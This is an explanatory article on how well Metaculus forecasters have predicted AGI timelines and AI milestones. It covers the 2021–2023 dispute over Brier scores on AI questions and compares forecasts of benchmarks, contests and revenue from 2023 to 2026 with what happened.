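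As a different approach, Metaculus proposed an annual AGI benchmarking event that would test the most general systems on tasks their developers would not know in advance. Forecasters would have predicted the results a year ahead and received feedback every year. The results would also have measured how general each system was, rather than just whether it was general. One commenter worried that a well-publicized contest would push labs to advance AI faster, and said that at least three other people connected with the research group Rethink Priorities agreed. Metaculus called this an important concern and promised to consider the consequences before going ahead. It does not appear to have held the event.

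### Distant deadlines and a self-selected crowd

The incentives are as weak here as on Metaculus's other distant questions. Question 3479 closes in 2200, so if it resolves in September 2027, even someone who held a good forecast from the first day would get only about 4% of the full score. The question had 682 comments by the second half of 2026, but a keen minority could have written them, so they don't show that most of the 1,800 forecasters keep their answers up to date.

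The people who answer are not a random sample either. Those who expect AGI soon are more likely to find the question interesting, which could make the median too early. Forecasts from October 31, 2022, are consistent with this. Metaculus users gave weakly general AI a 50% chance by 2028. The superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gave only about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. These are very different questions, but the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, fell in between, giving a 31% chance of AGI by 2030.

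The reply is that less enthusiastic groups have forecast AI progress poorly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts were closer, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) also wrote that top forecasters underestimate AI every year. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year.

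This weakens the argument that a crowd of AI enthusiasts must be wrong, but it doesn't show that their dates are right. The median forecast made in March 2023 for weakly general AI has proved too early, even though AI progress since then has mostly beaten expectations. Forecasters may have judged the technology well but underestimated how long the formal tests would take. Alexander accuses Metaculus and prediction markets of "gaming resolution criteria". That seems unfair as a claim about motives, but question 3479 shows why users get frustrated.

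### The gap before superintelligence

The third question depends on the first. In early 2022 the median gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 13.5 months. By November 2024, as casens's question showed, it had tripled. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) shows a shorter median for July 2025, and it has changed little since:

| Forecast made | Median gap | Quartiles | Forecasters |
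|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1–141.6 months | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8.2–120 months | 320 |
| October 30, 2025 | 32.8 months | 9.5–135 months | 332 |
| July–October 2026 | 28.1 months | 8.5–117 months | 357 |

Although the forecast gap grew longer, the implied date for superintelligence moved earlier because the expected starting point had come so much closer. Adding the medians gives a date of about 2043 for forecasts made in early 2022 and about mid-2030 for those made in late 2024. The length of the gap is very uncertain: in the latest forecasts the upper quartile is almost 14 times the lower one, and in July 2025 forecasters gave a 12% chance to a gap of more than 50 years.

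Delays in question 3479 can distort this forecast too. The gap is measured from the arrival of weakly general AI, which presumably requires a system to have passed the weak tests. If AI keeps improving while the video game criterion remains unmet, the measured gap will be shorter than the time the technology needed. Readers could then mistake a short gap caused by the late start for evidence of a sudden takeoff.

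### What can be judged before the questions resolve

Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. Someone who gives general AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, but expects to give 50% next year, should already give 50%. If pₜ is today's probability for an event by a fixed date, then

pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁]

where the right-hand side is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Steady movement in one direction is therefore a sign that forecasters react too slowly to news.

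The rule applies to probabilities, and applying it to medians requires care. Each month without general AI should slightly lower the chance that it arrives by a given date, while its arrival would raise the chance to 100%. As long as the question is open, observers see only the small reductions. In December 2024, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 50% chance of arriving by December 11, 2026. By June 2026, they gave it about a 25% chance of arriving by November 2026. The median moved later over those 18 months, which could have happened even if every forecast had been perfect.

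The drop between October 2021 and March 2023 is more suspicious. The five known readings, including the one from April 20, 2022, give four moves, all towards earlier dates. If each direction were equally likely, four moves in a row would go the same way one time in eight. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because people tend to write down a forecast when it has just changed a lot. Several surprising models in a row could also have produced the same pattern without any mistake by the forecasters. One reader fitted a line to the medians from 2022 and found that they were getting closer by 16 years per year, which put AGI on October 31, 2023, but the trend ended instead.

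In a side question, Metaculus (2020) asked users what date its top forecasters would give, as of July 1, 2022, for the first AGI. When the question closed on April 26, 2022, the median of its 81 forecasters was May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. The answer was June 2030, earlier than the lower quartile. Gato appeared in the intervening two months, so new information explains some of the difference. But six days before the side question closed, the median on what appears to be the underlying question had already reached February 2032. Many of the 81 had probably not updated their forecasts, and anyone who compared the two pages could have seen that one was out of date.

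The three main forecasts are inconsistent with one another, though less so than they used to be. The latest medians put weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28.1 months later, in January 2030. General AI comes ten months after that, in November 2030, although a superintelligent system should be able to assemble a model car, as the general AI question requires. Hobbhahn found the same inconsistency in 2022, when the gap was about 14 years. By October 2025 it had shrunk to about three years. The current gap of ten months may not mean much, because adding medians to get the superintelligence date is only approximate and the third question has far fewer forecasters.

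## The 2021–2023 dispute over accuracy on AI questions

None of the main AGI questions has resolved, so anyone deciding how far to trust the forecast dates has to look at how Metaculus did on other AI questions. Two outside analysts and Metaculus itself did this between July 2021 and May 2023. They used overlapping sets of questions and got similar numbers, but disagreed about whether an average Brier score slightly above 0.2 is any good.

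### Did forecasters expect too much progress?

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, published *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions and their implications for AI timelines* in July 2021. He gathered 259 AI questions, 90 of them from Metaculus's separate AI subdomain. Of the 259, 64 had resolved and had some bearing on the pace of progress: 41 binary questions, 16 about a number and 7 about a date. Dillon used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. By then, a typical question had 39 predictions on the main site and 12 on the subdomain.

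The probabilities on the binary questions added up to 17.5, the number of developments to expect, but only 11 happened. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been 2.5%. Dillon warned that the real chance is higher, because one burst or lull in AI research affects many questions at once. A forecaster at the crowd's lower quartile would have expected 13.7 developments and put the chance of 11 or fewer at 25%.

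The Brier score on these questions was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected on average if the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated. The two can be close even when every forecast is too high, because such forecasts can score better than expected on some questions and worse on others. Suppose a crowd says 20% for events that happen 10% of the time. It scores 0.10, better than the 0.16 expected if 20% were correct. If it also says 70% for events that happen half the time, it scores 0.29 on those instead of 0.21. Someone who knew in advance that 27% of the developments would happen, and forecast 27% on all 41 questions, would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd.

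On the numerical questions, the forecasts did not lean either way, with eight results on the faster side and eight on the slower side. But the forecast ranges were far too narrow. Only 2 of the 16 results fell within the middle half of the forecast, compared with the 8 expected from a calibrated crowd. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would have about a 1 in 500 chance of so few. Both results within the middle half were counts of research papers, which Dillon thought were easier to extrapolate than most of the other quantities.

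Six of the seven date questions that had resolved by 2021 did so earlier than forecast. This doesn't by itself show that progress was surprisingly fast, because questions with later forecast dates, such as 2050, could have resolved by then only if they resolved early. Dillon therefore looked at all 41 date questions, including the open ones. The crowd had given 11 of them at least a 25% chance of resolving by 2021. Even at the bottom of the probability bands he used, nearly six of those would be expected to resolve, and four did.

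Dillon called all this weak evidence that forecasters expected more AI progress than occurred, which seems right. Some of the No results had little to do with AI's abilities. Nobody seemed to have attempted some of the tasks, and in another case a system had met the technical specification but its developers had not submitted it to a journal, as the question required. The analysis was also missing some overdue questions. A person who had written many of the AI questions told Dillon that up to 40 overdue ones would resolve within weeks, but eighteen months later they had not. That group could have been more than half as large as the one the analysis used.

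The binary questions also ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days. A tendency to expect too much within 11 weeks doesn't imply the same tendency over 20 years.

### The score of 0.237

The dispute started with a criticism Vasco Grilo made in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, posted on March 24, 2023. Grilo took the main figure from Metaculus's own track-record page. On questions in the category "artificial intelligence", the Community Prediction scored 0.237, averaged over the whole time each question was open, compared with 0.126 for all subjects. Grilo described this as close to random, since always answering 50% scores 0.25.

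The category contained about 46 resolved binary questions. Grilo pointed out that Metaculus filed other AI questions elsewhere and the Metaculus Prediction had scored 0.168 on the same category. A separate calculation from downloaded data gave 0.230 for the Community Prediction, so the figure from the track-record page was roughly right.

Grilo also tested whether the crowd revised its forecasts sensibly. If the next revision is always unpredictable, as it should be, then on average

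sum of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)

where p₀ is the first forecast in the period and p_T the last. The left side measures how much the forecast moved, and the right side how much uncertainty the movement removed. A crowd that keeps swinging without getting closer to certainty has too much on the left. In the second half of the AI questions' lives, the average movement was 0.0219 and the average reduction in uncertainty was 0.0144. This hints at overreaction, but Grilo could not rule out chance.

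AI questions with more of this excess movement also had worse Brier scores. Grilo based this correlation on 33 questions, and it was the only one of 17 to pass the usual 5% threshold, about what chance would produce. In the comments, Dillon offered a simpler explanation, that forecasters revise most when surprising news arrives, and questions with surprising news are hard to predict almost by definition.

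A commenter asked how the forecasts did well before resolution. Grilo replied with scores from the track-record page:

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community Prediction, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

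The Community Prediction on AI questions was no better than a constant 50% forecast a year ahead, and barely better six months ahead. The Metaculus Prediction appears more accurate further ahead, but each row covers fewer questions than the one above, and this must be mostly because the questions that stayed open for a year were different from the rest. Thirteen questions are too few to show much about either aggregate.

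The criticism soon spread to the AGI dates. Under Leong's post about them, a commenter wrote that Metaculus's forecasts on this subject were no more reliable than chance, and later explained that they gave no more information than a coin flip between two periods. Grilo suggested that the commenter might be thinking of the scores in the table, but didn't think it was obvious that people should ignore the forecasts. Only one AI question had been open three years before it resolved, so the table could not show how reliable forecasts for the 2030s were.

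Eighteen days after the first post, Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, widened the set to every category with AI in its name. That gave 64 binary questions, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.210 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.160. For comparison, Grilo built a simple rule that used only past results in the same categories:

probability of Yes = (Yes results so far + 1) / (resolved questions so far + 2)

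This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it scored 0.248 on the 56 AI questions Grilo could apply it to. So Grilo, who published the 0.237 figure, had also published a better score for Metaculus before the company answered.

### Metaculus's reply

Metaculus (2023) responded on May 30 with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, by Peter Mühlbacher and Peter Scoblic, two of its employees. They scored 64 binary questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 continuous questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. The 64 binary questions are not Dillon's 64, which included numbers and dates. Scores are averages over the time that each question was open, and lower is better:

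| Forecast | Brier score (64 binary questions) | CRPS (88 continuous questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline is a constant 50% for binary questions and a uniform distribution for continuous ones. Metaculus said that both of its aggregates "robustly outperform naïve baselines", and that the claim that it performed near chance depended on a small subset of its AI questions or on treating 0.207 as equivalent to a coin flip.

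The complaint about the subset was fair but made little difference, because Grilo's wider set had already given nearly the same score. The Metaculus Prediction's score is less certain, because Grilo had found 0.160 for 64 questions, while Metaculus now reported 0.182 and did not explain the difference.

### How good is 0.207?

Grilo and Metaculus interpreted the score of 0.210 very differently. Grilo noted that a forecaster would get this score by giving a probability of 54.2% to every question that resolved Yes and 45.8% to every question that resolved No. Using such probabilities instead of 50% would rarely change a decision.

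Metaculus started from the expected Brier score of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, p(1 − p):

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

The expected score is worse than 0.207 for any probability between about 29% and 71%. A crowd that always says 30% or 70%, and is right to do so, therefore scores 0.21. Grilo compared that score to 45.8% and 54.2%, but the crowd's forecasts would be quite useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for an event. Metaculus was right that the distance from 0.25 understates how informative forecasts can be. However, the formula shows only that good forecasters could score 0.207, and bad forecasters could also get that score.

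Metaculus then simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd. It treated the average Community Prediction on each of the 64 questions as the true probability, drew a random Yes or No for each, and calculated the Brier score for the whole set. It repeated this many times, and nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207. Metaculus argued that nobody can conclude the forecasts are near chance if the data can't rule out perfect calibration.

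This doesn't follow, because results on 64 questions can be compatible with both perfect calibration and much worse calibration. For forecasts like these, luck typically moves the average score by about 0.027 (one standard error). Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, which is only 1.6 standard errors from 0.207. That is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so "robustly" is too strong a word for the binary result.

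A different comparison favors Metaculus. If the outcomes really were coin flips, confident forecasts would do worse than 0.25, because a forecast of p would have an expected score of

0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

The simulation implies that a calibrated crowd with the community's forecasts would average roughly 0.19, or 0.06 better than 0.25. If the outcomes were coin flips, the same forecasts would average about 0.31, or 0.06 worse than 0.25. The actual score is more than three standard errors better than 0.31. This estimate is rough and treats the questions as independent, but it is strong evidence that the forecasts were related to the outcomes.

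Still, a forecaster can beat a coin flip just by knowing that most proposed developments don't happen on time. Metaculus did not report how many of the 64 questions resolved Yes. If the share was 29% or lower, someone who knew it and gave it as the answer to every question would have at least matched the Community Prediction. In Grilo's original category the share was 36.5%, and giving that answer to every question would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. This strategy requires hindsight. The community beat Grilo's rule of succession, which doesn't require hindsight, by 0.038 on the wider set, although the two scores cover slightly different questions.

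### Harder questions or weaker forecasts

By any of these figures, the Community Prediction did much worse on AI than on other subjects. Metaculus suspected that AI questions are intrinsically harder. Grilo's rule scored 0.248 on AI questions and 0.247 on all questions, so AI questions are not harder in the simplest sense of having outcomes closer to an even split. AI outcomes could still be harder to predict from the evidence available at the time, but a Brier score can't distinguish that from poor use of the evidence.

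Grilo found that the Metaculus Prediction was barely better than the Community Prediction across all subjects, scoring 0.122 against 0.127 (lower is better). On AI questions, Grilo put its lead at 0.050 and Metaculus put it at 0.025. Both aggregates draw on the same forecasts, so those forecasts already contained some of the information needed for better answers, and taking the simple median made poor use of it. The difficulty of the questions alone therefore can't explain the whole gap. Metaculus now shows readers only the Community Prediction, which did worse on binary AI questions.

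The mix of subjects also limits what the average can show. The questions covered AI capabilities, but also export bans, funding for AI labs, legislation, company strategy, hardware and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus conceded that a good record across all of these doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question. It argued that forecasters who misjudge basics such as access to hardware will probably misjudge AGI too, but that they may still be wrong about AGI even if they get the basics right.

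### Better on numbers than on events?

Metaculus's result was stronger on the continuous questions. The community's CRPS was 44% below the baseline, while its Brier score was 17% below. Metaculus resampled the 88 questions many times to see how far luck could have moved the score, and the community did as badly as the uniform baseline in fewer than one in a thousand of the resampled sets.

Metaculus went further and claimed that its forecasters had performed considerably better on continuous questions than on binary ones, reasoning that CRPS is an average of Brier scores. But at many of the thresholds being averaged, the answer is obvious. Suppose a range runs from 0 to 100 and everyone knows that the outcome lies between 40 and 60. The answer is then certain at four-fifths of the thresholds. A forecaster who knows only this, and spreads the probability evenly between 40 and 60, will average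 0.033, against 0.087 for the baseline. Question writers seldom post binary questions that easy, so the lower score on continuous questions doesn't show greater skill.

In the comments, Mühlbacher wrote that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the continuous AI questions where it did worst. The Metaculus Prediction pushed those forecasts further towards the extremes and made the errors worse. CRPS penalizes overconfident errors far less than the log score does. This helps explain why Metaculus reported that its forecasts beat the baseline comfortably, while Prieto, using log scores two months later, found that they beat it only narrowly in the tournament. The two results are not independent, because Metaculus had included the tournament's questions in its set.

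Dillon had seen the same overconfidence in 2021, when 14 of 16 results fell outside the middle half of the forecast. People who use Metaculus's numerical AI forecasts should probably treat the published ranges as too narrow, at least for questions from that period.

A reader asked for the data and code so others could reproduce the analysis, and mentioned an "obvious conflict of interest". Metaculus was judging its own product a year after receiving its largest grant to improve it. Mühlbacher pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to send the code or tidy it up for release. Grilo's score of 0.210 partially checks the binary result, but it came from Metaculus's track-record page too. The continuous scores had no comparable check.

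### Scores since 2023

These figures cover forecasts made before mid-2023, mostly before ChatGPT's release. Metaculus edited its post in March 2024, but it does not appear to have rescored its whole set of AI questions, although many more have resolved.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), the closest later analysis, covers all subjects. It compared the Community Prediction with three AI models on 568 binary questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The community's Brier score was 0.084, and the best model's was 0.161. The difference between 0.084 and 0.207 does not show that Metaculus has improved, because most of the questions were not about AI and Spiro does not state at what point in each question's life the forecasts were taken. Timing makes a large difference. In March 2023, the site's score for all subjects was 0.126 averaged over time and 0.092 at resolution.

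Spiro also measured the direction of the errors by subject. On 16 technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the community's probabilities for Yes were 25 percentage points too high on average, which is consistent with the excess of about 16 points on Dillon's binary questions. On eight technology questions that resolved afterwards, the probabilities were 8 points too low, but eight questions are too few to establish that the bias reversed.

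Metaculus users expected too much AI progress before 2021, but lowering later forecasts to correct for this could make them less accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 survey outside Metaculus were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI revenue growth, so lowering their revenue forecasts would have made them worse.

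## Forecasts of AI milestones from 2023 to 2026

Since the dispute over its accuracy, a number of Metaculus questions about specific AI milestones have come due.

### Ten milestones

The table selects questions by when they were due, because choosing only resolved questions would favor events that came early, as with Dillon's date questions. Deadlines had to fall between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, and for questions about a date, the median forecast had to fall before mid-January 2026, whether or not the event had happened by then. Each question also needed a public forecast and a reasonably clear outcome. The size of the error did not affect selection.

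Half of the questions are about benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems for school students, and FrontierMath has much harder problems whose answers a computer can check. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects.

| Milestone | Opened | Community Prediction | Outcome | Error |
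|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by 2025 | December 2021 | 95% | 94.8% | 0.2 points too high |
| Gold at the informatics olympiad | September 2022 | November 28, 2025 | February 3, 2025 | About 10 months too late |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2024 | November 2023 | $4.07 billion | About $5.5 billion | 26% too low |
| AI wins a Codeforces programming contest in 2024 | January 2024 | 1% | No | Brier score 0.0001 |
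| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem before July 2025 | Unknown | 1% | No | Brier score 0.0001 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | September 2024 | January 7, 2026 | Not reached by the end of 2025 | Too early |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | December 2024 | 65.7%, later 42.4% | 40.7% | 25 points too high, later 1.7 |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by the end of 2025 | Unknown | 79.8%, later 81.8% | 80.9% | 1.1 points too low, later 0.9 too high |
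| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | December 2024 | $17.5 billion, later $29.9 billion | $30.4 billion | 42% too low, later 2% |
| Best score on Humanity's Last Exam before 2026 | March 2025 | 64.6%, later 51.9% | About 38% | 26 points too high, later 14 |

Progress beat the forecasts on the informatics olympiad and both revenue questions. It fell short on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the 90% mark on SWE-bench. The other four forecasts were close.

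Most of these forecasts have no exact date, so it is hard to compare them at a fixed time before the outcome. Some early forecasts also came from very few people (5 for SWE-bench, 9 for revenue and 15 for FrontierMath), so one or two enthusiasts could have moved the median a long way.

### Benchmarks in 2025

Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) opened on December 4, 2024, when the record was 2%. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 24% later that month. The middle half of the question's early forecast distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%, but progress was slower than that for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the best single run at 29% in mid-October, and the record rose to 40.7% in the last ten weeks of the year. Metaculus shows that the community's later estimate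 of 42.4% was close to this result.

Forecasters also started too high on Humanity's Last Exam. The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI on the full* (2025) fell from 64.6% with 14 forecasters to 55.4% with 24 and 51.9% with 54. According to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), the record on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard was 38.3% in early February 2026. That is below even the lower quartile of the last Metaculus forecast, 40.1%. Metaculus may have settled its question on a higher figure if its criteria allow results that companies report themselves.

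The SWE-bench forecasts depended heavily on who answered. The early median for Metaculus's question *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* was only about a percentage point below the result. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team asked about the same benchmark and deadline in its own series on the site. The ten forecasters who answered had a median of 94.2% when the question closed in February 2025, which was 13 points too high.

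Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) was also too optimistic, since the record was still nine points below 90% a week before the median date. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) was July 2025. AI systems passed 75% sometime that year, so this forecast was off by at most seven months.

The near-perfect MATH forecast is weak evidence of foresight. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) let people update their forecasts until the deadline, by which time most of them could look up the record score. On the other benchmarks, forecasters mostly overestimated progress, whereas those in the Forecasting AI Progress tournament had underestimated it.

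### Contests and unsolved problems

Beck (2024), in *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*, drew 489 forecasters. Their final probability of about 1% flatters them somewhat, because by December the year was nearly over. The community's baseline score gives a better idea of the whole year. It compares a forecast with a constant 50%, and if p is the probability given to the actual outcome, then

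baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Metaculus gave the community 89.8, which corresponds to a typical probability of 93% for No, and so about 7% for Yes.

qumeric (2022), in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, asked about informatics, the programming counterpart of the mathematics olympiad. The 41 forecasters expected gold almost ten months later than it came. The 2025 mathematics olympiad brought another success. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes how an experimental OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score there in July.

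That result did not settle Metaculus' question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International* (2021), because OpenAI had not released the model. Its 296 forecasters expected an open-source winner in August 2026. In November 2025, 28 forecasters on a related question expected a publicly available language model to reach gold by late July 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the July 2026 olympiad, a year after the best models had all failed the hardest problem.

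Research mathematics produced much larger errors. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million reward, and only one had been solved by July 2025. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) set that month as its deadline, and 73 forecasters sensibly gave it about a 1% chance. On *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 230 forecasters gave Yes a 38% chance. In November 2025, the median forecast for the next solution, by a person or a machine, was September 2031. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months later.

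The 182 Metaculus forecasters who answered *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had been more optimistic, giving a 58% chance. That is hard to reconcile with the median of September 2031. The lower quartile of that forecast was October 2028, so it gave less than a 25% chance of a solution before 2028. That forecast came from only 61 people, which may explain part of the gap.

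A question could formally resolve long after an AI has done the mathematics. Metaculus's *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2025, the median forecast was still June 2035. Like the forecasts on general AI, these forecasts depend on judgments about both the technology and the resolution procedure.

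### Revenue and company value

In March 2025, the middle half of the forecast distribution for Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) ran from $11.1 billion to $28.3 billion, below the eventual result of $30.4 billion. According to Metaculus, the Harvard student series had a median of $18.2 billion on the same question in February, so its forecasters made nearly the same error. A later estimate of $29.9 billion was almost right, but the companies had probably reported much of the year's growth by then.

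Forecasters had made a smaller error in the same direction the year before, when they underestimated OpenAI's revenue. The upper quartile of forecasts on Metaculus' *What will OpenAI's estimated Annual Recurring Revenue (ARR) be in 2024?* (2023) was $4.69 billion, but Epoch AI puts the company's annualized revenue at about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. The official answer may be lower if it uses an estimate from earlier in the year.

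Metaculus also hosts questions based on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. Beside one of these questions, it lists a forecast of when OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would first be worth $1 trillion. In late 2025, 71 forecasters put the probability at 47.2% for 2026 and 31.7% for 2027. Anthropic passed $1 trillion in 2026, the year they had considered most likely but far from certain.

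### The yearly contests

Every January, Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, holds a forecasting contest that includes questions on AI. These contests test forecasts made almost a year ahead. Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) counted only the forecasts standing on January 21, and Metaculus hid the Community Prediction until February 1.

Metaculus has done well overall in these contests. Alexander's *Who Predicted 2023?* reports that its forecasts beat 99.5% of entrants on fifty questions. For 2025, Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* gives the Metaculus community a Brier score of 0.17 on 32 binary questions, compared with 0.21 for the blogger who wrote it. Neither source gives a separate score for AI, and most of the questions they discuss are about other subjects, such as politics and the economy.

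For 2026, readers suggested all the questions, and the prizes totaled $10,000. One question is whether the United States will enact an AI safety law or executive order during the year. Another is about AI songs in the charts. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader's estimates for it ranged from 5% to 80%, depending on how much human work such a song could involve. According to the same discussion, Metaculus had annulled a 2025 question about an AI placing a Starbucks order.

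The 2026 contest also covers a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. The question, which Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* copies, is whether an AI will reach three hours at 80% reliability in 2026. Todd says this happened in April.

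### The wider record

Todd mainly used LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who forecast AI progress. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The forecasts below come from LEAP and similar sources, not from Metaculus.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd; most others were lower) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd; most others were lower) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
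| METR's measure at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment yet. Todd thought the forecasters' prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 might be too high.

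Mathematics was again the biggest surprise. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by December 2027. The Metaculus medians, which fell in the 2030s, were much closer than the researchers' date, though Metaculus users made their forecasts nearly a year after the survey and answered different questions.

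Metaculus users overestimated progress on FrontierMath, while LEAP's forecasters underestimated it. The small early group on Metaculus expected a score of 66% by the end of 2025, while most LEAP forecasters expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The Metaculus question came from a community organized around a survey of AI progress. Epoch AI found that half of the survey's 421 participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. If many of the same people answered on Metaculus, that would help explain the high forecasts. But the survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was only 40%, so the participants' views can't fully explain them.

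### Reliance on the status quo

One explanation is that forecasters learn to bet on things staying as they are. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 2% every year will have a worse record than one who says almost zero, and there is a 55% chance that it won't happen in the first 30 years.

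Even after a catastrophe happens, the Brier score hardly separates a forecaster who said 2% every year from one who said 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus allows. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, their total penalties are 0.980 and 0.998. The log score separates them much more clearly, with totals of −4.9 and −7.0. Metaculus's log scoring rule therefore does penalize too much faith in the status quo, but only after the rare event has happened.

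Sempere also suggested that forecasters had adapted to a long period of slow technological change. This explanation fits LEAP's low forecasts for FrontierMath and the forecasts on famous mathematical problems, which had gone unsolved for decades. But it does not fit Metaculus's benchmark questions for 2025. After o3, a forecaster who expected no change would have forecast 24% for FrontierMath and about 72% for SWE-bench. The early FrontierMath group forecast 66%, and the Harvard group forecast 94% for SWE-bench. Both groups overestimated the change.

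Forecasts that favor the status quo are also often correct. The Entropic Thoughts reviewer beat the community by doubting that US deportations would double in a year, but lost to it by doubting that Elon Musk would fall out with Donald Trump.

### Straight lines and faster trends

Todd gives two other reasons for forecasting too little progress. One is misreading benchmark scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% equals a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had tended to treat it like a rise from 10% to 12%. The other is that AI progress sped up in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

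Metaculus forecasters underestimated the three companies' combined revenue even though they expected growth to compound. Epoch AI estimates that this revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. It can't have grown by more than that during 2024, so adding the same number of dollars again would give at most $12.8 billion, less than the community's median of $17.5 billion. In the survey that supplied the question, many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. They also started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, though tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion.

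It helps to convert benchmark scores into odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. FrontierMath's odds rose from 0.32 after o3 to 0.69 at the end of 2025, a factor of about 2.2, while the early Metaculus forecast implied a factor of 6. On SWE-bench, where the Harvard group had expected a factor of about 6, the odds rose by a factor of 1.7. Some survey respondents had argued that benchmark scores approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb, a view that would lead to overestimates like these.

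The same calculation shows how hard 2026 was to forecast. If FrontierMath's odds had grown by another factor of 2.2, the score would have been about 60% at the end of 2026. Measured from the 2% record before o3, however, the odds had risen 34-fold by the end of 2025, and another rise of that size would give 96%. The actual score was 94% by September. A forecaster using the right scale could have defended either projection, depending on whether they treated the December 2024 jump as a one-off or part of the trend. Todd describes this uncertainty.

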